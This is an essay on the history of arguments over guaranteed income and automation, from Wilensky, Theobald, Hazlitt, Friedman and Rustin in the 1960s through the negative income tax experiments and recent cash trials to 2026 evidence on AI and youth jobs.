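The sociologist Harold Wilensky (1967) doubted that an age of leisure was coming. In *Technology, Work and Leisure*, a talk to a Canadian industrial relations conference, he calculated that skilled urban workers put in 1,900 to 2,500 hours a year, about as many as in the thirteenth century. He argued that free time seemed to have grown only because people compared the present with the worst years of the Industrial Revolution. New York's electricians had won a 25-hour week but worked 45 or 50 hours with overtime. Women spent 50 to 80 hours a week on housework, child care and paid jobs combined, and people at the top worked longer than before.

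The unemployed, the old and the unskilled had gained the most free time, and Wilensky found that they wanted to work. He wrote that the "leisure stricken" and the "poverty stricken" were becoming the same people. He enthusiastically supported an income floor for families but rejected the idea that the average citizen would soon have no useful work to do. He wanted the government to create jobs, including jobs of three or four hours a day for older people and for women whose children had grown up.

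Wilensky's interviews in the Detroit area in 1960 bear on Theobald's warning about slavery. He questioned 105 white people who were on relief and had been out of work for at least a year. Detroit made people work for their relief, and he asked them to name the best job they had ever had. Many named the relief job, in which they tended furnaces, helped school janitors or wiped blackboards for teachers. These people did not feel like slaves. Some of them may have had only bad jobs to compare it with, and they seem to have liked being useful, but they could have been useful in a voluntary job too. The interviews are therefore good evidence for offering such work, but little evidence on whether anyone should have to do it. In the discussion after the talk, a Canadian official named Waisglass suggested that people needed "a function in life" and not work as such, which was close to Theobald's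 position. Wilensky replied that any work that needed doing could be meaningful if somebody organized it well and gave it dignity.

Wilensky's findings on television fit Theobald's argument less well. In nine out of ten American homes the set was on for five or six hours a day. A large group of the 1,354 men he interviewed around Detroit watched westerns and detective shows for hours and wished they could stop, but could not. Sports fans, by contrast, watched with enthusiasm and knew all the batting averages. Adults who had not finished elementary school watched for 4.3 hours a day, and those with more than four years of college watched for 3.0. Wilensky thought such differences by education were small, though this one comes to about nine hours a week, and some of it may reflect age or unemployment.

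Theobald could have replied that these viewers were products of the existing schools, and that a better education would produce different habits. That may be true, but nobody could test it until the better schools existed. The Peace Corps, which Wilensky himself praised, was stronger evidence. It sent Americans abroad to do hard work for little more than their living expenses and still had more applicants than places, which showed that at least some people, mostly young, would take on a challenge without much pay.

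Linstromberg also mentioned the Peace Corps, but he was less confident about everyone else. He compared society to an old man who has looked forward to retirement all his life and grows apprehensive as the day approaches. He thought free time would grow faster than people's ability to use it, and that some might never acquire that ability. He wrote that society would need an acceptable way to separate "the fit from the unfit", and suggested that a wide enough choice of recreation might keep the unfit from boredom.

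Theobald had no such category, because he thought nearly everyone had great undeveloped potential. But in 1964 he accepted that adults raised under the old system would "remain chained to our past", and that much of the benefit would go to their children. He had less to offer the parents. The exception was the version of committed spending for people who chose to leave their jobs, which would have helped well-paid workers most.

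## 1965–2026: The dispute over separating income from employment

By 1966 the guaranteed income had opponents on both the right and the left. The journalist Henry Hazlitt thought it would make workers support idlers. The civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin feared that rich people would use it to buy off poor people. The economist Robert Heilbroner had no objection in principle but thought it was much too early.

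### Who would support people who refused to work

Hazlitt's attack, published by FEE, began with the word "right". Hazlitt argued that just as a creditor's right to repayment puts a duty on the debtor, a right to an income without working is a claim on what somebody else has earned. Income ultimately consists of goods and services that somebody has to produce, so people with jobs would have to support those who would not work as well as those who could not.

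Hazlitt also expected a guaranteed income to leave less to share. He imagined a father of two who earned $2,500 a year from unpleasant, irregular work. Under a guarantee of $3,130, the official poverty line for a family of four, the man would get a check for $630. He would soon realize that he could quit and collect the full $3,130. Hazlitt left out Theobald's 10% premium on earnings, but including it would have changed little, since the man would have gained only $250 for a year's work, or about $5 a week.

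Theobald answered that machines would do the work, so the income would come from their output and not from other people's labor. This is a good answer if machines can produce most things without workers. Somebody would still own the machines, and Hazlitt would have objected to taxing the owners too. But shareholders who live on dividends have little ground to object to other people having an income without working.

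In 1966, however, most of the money would have come from workers. Hazlitt calculated that net incomes of $6,000 or less supplied nearly 80% of income tax revenue. He also quoted William Vogt, who had written in Theobald's own anthology that millions of service jobs were unfilled. If Vogt was right, the country still needed people to do its dirty work.

Hazlitt asked why everybody could not simply work in the mornings if there was less work to do. Theobald could have replied that a teenager without a diploma cannot do an engineer's work in the afternoons. That reply is fair for skilled work, but employers could have split many factory and office jobs between workers.

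### Friedman's negative income tax

Some of Hazlitt's allies on the free-market right wanted their own version of a guaranteed income. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax in 1962. A family with an income above a threshold would pay tax, and a family below it would receive half the shortfall.

Peel gives figures for a family of four under Friedman's plan, for whom the threshold was $3,000. If the family earned $2,000, it would receive half the $1,000 shortfall, giving it $2,500 in total. With no earnings it would receive $1,500. Earning $2,000 would therefore make it $1,000 better off, compared with $200 under Theobald's plan. But at Theobald's original rates the same family would have received $3,200 if nobody worked, more than twice what Friedman's plan offered.

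Raising Friedman's floor would have been expensive. If payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family with a floor of $3,130 would receive them until it earned $6,260. The median family income in 1964 was $6,569, so nearly half of all families would have qualified for a payment. To keep the cost down, Friedman set a low floor and Theobald gave up most of the incentive to work.

Their choices reflected different purposes. Friedman expected poor people to keep working and wanted to add to their wages. He hoped eventually to abolish public housing, farm price supports, and old-age and unemployment insurance, and he opposed the minimum wage because he thought it priced unskilled people out of jobs. Theobald wanted people to be able to live without a wage because he thought many would have to.

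Theobald and Friedman agreed that officials should not supervise how poor people lived. Coleman (2022) explains in *Getting Tough or Rolling Back the State* that Friedman saw the end of such policing as a main advantage of his plan. Hazlitt wanted recipients to be required by law to work, to receive goods instead of cash, and to lose the vote until they had repaid the aid. On this question Friedman was much closer to Theobald than to Hazlitt.

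### Rustin's warning

The resemblance to Friedman's plan worried Rustin, who had organized the 1963 March on Washington and signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. He was answering Nat Hentoff's endorsement of Theobald in *Partisan Review*. Hentoff (1965) had himself warned that, given Americans' values at the time, the guaranteed income might produce a bland society run by technique, like the one the French thinker Jacques Ellul described. He therefore wanted to change education and the meaning of work as well. In *New Radicalism* he hoped that middle-class people would join the poor in demanding these changes once machines had made them useless too.

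Rustin (1965) asked who would bring about this social revolution. He argued that without a mass movement behind them, radical ideas are taken over by people who already hold power. The guaranteed income could then become "a device whereby the haves buy off the have-nots", he wrote in *New Radicalism*, and the have-nots would have no part in production. He wanted radicals to work with existing organizations. The NAACP, the country's largest civil rights group, had over half a million members, and he doubted that any of the student radicals' community projects had more than fifty steady local members.

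Rustin's warning raises the question of bargaining power. Workers can strike, but people who live on a government check have nothing to withhold. Theobald's constitutional guarantee would have protected them somewhat, though not against rising prices. He could also have said, as Erich Fromm did, that an income lets people refuse bad jobs. But refusing jobs gives power only to people whom employers still want to hire. If Theobald's forecast was right, employers would no longer want many people, which makes Rustin's objection stronger.

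In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared workers to horses in a fable. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, before cars and tractors replaced them, and no amount of extra government spending would have saved them. Any horse that owned stocks and bonds, however, would have done very well. The reviewer thought that machines could in principle do the same to human workers, but that a rich democracy would not allow it, because people without jobs would still have votes and incomes there depended more and more on political power.

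Later American experience gives some support to both men. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, cash welfare for poor families with children lost roughly half its buying power in a typical state, because legislatures did not raise it with prices. Social Security, which Congress tied to prices in 1972, kept its value. Nearly every family expected to receive Social Security, while welfare went only to the poor, who were a minority. The income Theobald proposed was a right for everyone, but in any year most working families would have received nothing from it. It would probably have been politically secure only if machines had displaced much of the middle class, as Hentoff expected.

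### Heilbroner's long run

Heilbroner thought Theobald was right about the distant future. In 1963 Heilbroner had dismissed the guaranteed income as "a cute idea", but he signed the Triple Revolution memorandum the next year. In March 1966 he reviewed *The Shape of Automation* by Herbert Simon, a social scientist who expected markets to cope with new machines. Heilbroner argued that employment had an upper limit because people would eventually have enough goods. He would accept a guaranteed income in the long run, "but the long run is still a long way off".

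He based the limit on Simon's own forecast that average family income would reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. At the same 3% growth rate, it would reach $224,000 within a century. Technology Job Is No Excuse's 2013 blog post *Automation Anxiety* quotes his conclusion that demand must hit a ceiling "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium".

In his reply that May, Theobald (1966) told Heilbroner to make up his mind, since he could not both prepare for the change and wait to see whether it came. He thought events had already disproved Heilbroner's view that the plan was politically impossible. He also argued that children then in Head Start, the new federal preschool program, would go to college in a startlingly different world.

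This is a reason to prepare, but not to introduce the whole plan at once. A payment that removed most of the reward for low-paid work would reduce output if jobs still needed filling, but delay would leave people in poverty if jobs were disappearing. A government unsure which was true could sensibly try a modest income floor and see what happened.

Simon also wrote to the magazine, pointing out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. Heilbroner himself had used these facts against Theobald. Simon was confident that people could think up reasonable ways to spend $112,000 a year "without vomiting". Incomes grew much more slowly than he predicted, but Americans have so far kept finding things to buy.

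### The commission's answer

In 1964, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that slow growth, not machines, was the main cause of the high unemployment of the late 1950s.

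The commission reasoned that if each worker produces more every year, the economy needs fewer workers for the same output, and if the labor force is also growing, more people need jobs. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output therefore has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to rise by about 2.8% a year and the labor force by 1.9%, with hours falling slowly. Output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

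The commission agreed with Theobald that the task was difficult, but thought the government could achieve it by cutting taxes and spending more. Output had grown by 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, when unemployment rose, and by about 4.6% a year from 1960 to 1965, when unemployment fell.

By the same arithmetic, Theobald's longer forecast was extreme. For the economy to need only a tenth as many workers by 2000, productivity would have had to grow nearly 7 percentage points a year faster than output for thirty-five years. From 1947 to 1965, productivity in the private economy grew by 3.2% a year and output by 3.5%.

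The commission acknowledged that machines hurt particular people. The number of farmers and farmworkers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". The commission's proposed "employer of last resort" plan, which Theobald opposed, would begin with 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find work, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion.

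The commission also recommended a floor under family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax. Hazlitt exaggerated when he reported this as a recommendation of "guaranteed incomes for all", because the commission had in mind families who could not provide for themselves. It thought nearly everyone else should earn a living, and that people could hardly get the same dignity and self-respect any other way. Theobald had spent several years arguing against this view.

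### What happened to unemployment

In 1963, Theobald forecast in The Nation that no conceivable growth would stop unemployment from rising, but this soon looked wrong. The unemployment rate had been 7.1% in May 1961. By February 1966 it was 3.8%, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014), and it averaged 3.5% in 1969. The economy added about ten million civilian jobs between early 1961 and the end of 1966, while the labor force grew by seven million.

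Theobald could have pointed to the Vietnam War, which helps to explain the very low unemployment of the late 1960s because it increased government spending and took young men out of the job market. But unemployment had already fallen to about 4% by the end of 1965, and the commission gave much of the credit to the 1964 tax cut.

Unemployment did not rise steadily later either. It reached 10.8% in late 1982 and fell to 3.4% in early 2023, with other recessions and recoveries in between. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 70 million in 1964 to more than 160 million.

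Theobald thought the official unemployment rate missed people who had stopped looking for work, and that group did grow among men. About 97% of men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1960s, compared with about 89% in 2023. But so many women took jobs that the share of all adults in work rose from about 56% to 60%. His forecast was therefore wrong for the country as a whole for sixty years. He was more accurate about who would suffer most when jobs were scarce, since young, unskilled and Black workers continued to have much higher unemployment than others.

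### What people did with guaranteed money

Between 1968 and 1980, the federal government conducted four negative income tax experiments to test whether people would stop working if they had an income. Researchers randomly assigned low-income families to receive payments or to serve as a comparison group. Most payments lasted three years, though some families in Seattle and Denver received them for five.

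| Place | Began | Families, including comparison group | Payment with no earnings, as share of poverty line | Reduction for each dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968 | About 1,350 | 50–125% | 30–70 cents |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970 | About 800 | 50–100% | 30–70 cents |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970 | About 4,800 | About 95–140% | 50–80 cents |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971 | About 1,800 | 75–100% | 40–60 cents |

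The economist Philip Robins (1985) compared the results of the four experiments in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*. On average, husbands worked about two weeks less a year than men in the comparison group, wives and single mothers about three weeks less, and young people about four. Wives had worked fewer hours to begin with, so three weeks was a much larger share of their working year. Hazlitt was right that people would work less, but the widespread idleness he had predicted did not occur. Some teenagers stayed in school longer, which Theobald would have counted as work.

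The results did not help the idea politically. Researchers who presented them to Congress in the late 1970s did not make the limits of the findings clear, so the results seemed more conclusive than they were. Early analyses from Seattle and Denver also suggested that the payments broke up marriages. Fromm had thought it an advantage that a woman with an income could leave her husband, but many politicians disagreed. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data in 1990 and found no such effect on marriages.

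The largest recent American trial came closer to Theobald's idea of a payment without conditions. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and kept the full amount however much they earned.

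In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or a little under two full-time weeks a year. This is close to the figure for husbands in the older experiments. Recipients were also 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force, and their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower. The researchers later revised these estimates to 3.9 points and about $2,000.

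The findings on time and job choice are harder to reconcile with Theobald's argument. Over three years of extra income, recipients increased their leisure time most, though some of this may have been activity that Theobald valued, such as time with friends. The researchers found no significant increase in education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but did not get better jobs, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small improvements in job quality.

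A smaller German trial had more encouraging results. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the research institute DIW Berlin helped study them. According to results published in April 2025, recipients worked about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, but were more likely to change jobs and take up further study or training. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and started with moderate incomes, so they could take risks more freely than a poor parent could.

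These trials test only part of Theobald's proposal. A person who knows that the money will stop in three years has a good reason to keep a job, and a lifetime guarantee might lead more people to quit. A temporary trial can also overstate the drop in work, because someone who wants a few months off may take them while the payments last. None of the trials used his rule that a family would lose 90 cents of its payment for every dollar earned, which would probably have discouraged work more than the trials' gentler rules did.

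The trials also reached too few people to change the society around them. When only a thousand people can refuse bad jobs, employers hire somebody else, which they could not do if everyone had the same guarantee. The recipients had attended ordinary schools, and most of their friends still had jobs. Theobald thought people would use their freedom well once schools and communities had changed too, and no cash trial has tested that idea. The trials also did not test Hazlitt's worry about taxpayers, since nobody raised taxes on the participants' neighbors to fund the payments.

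### AI and jobs in 2026

The evidence on whether AI is now taking jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Donald Michael had warned of this pattern in 1962. But a Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain some of the decline, since young people are usually the first to suffer when firms stop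 hiring for any reason.
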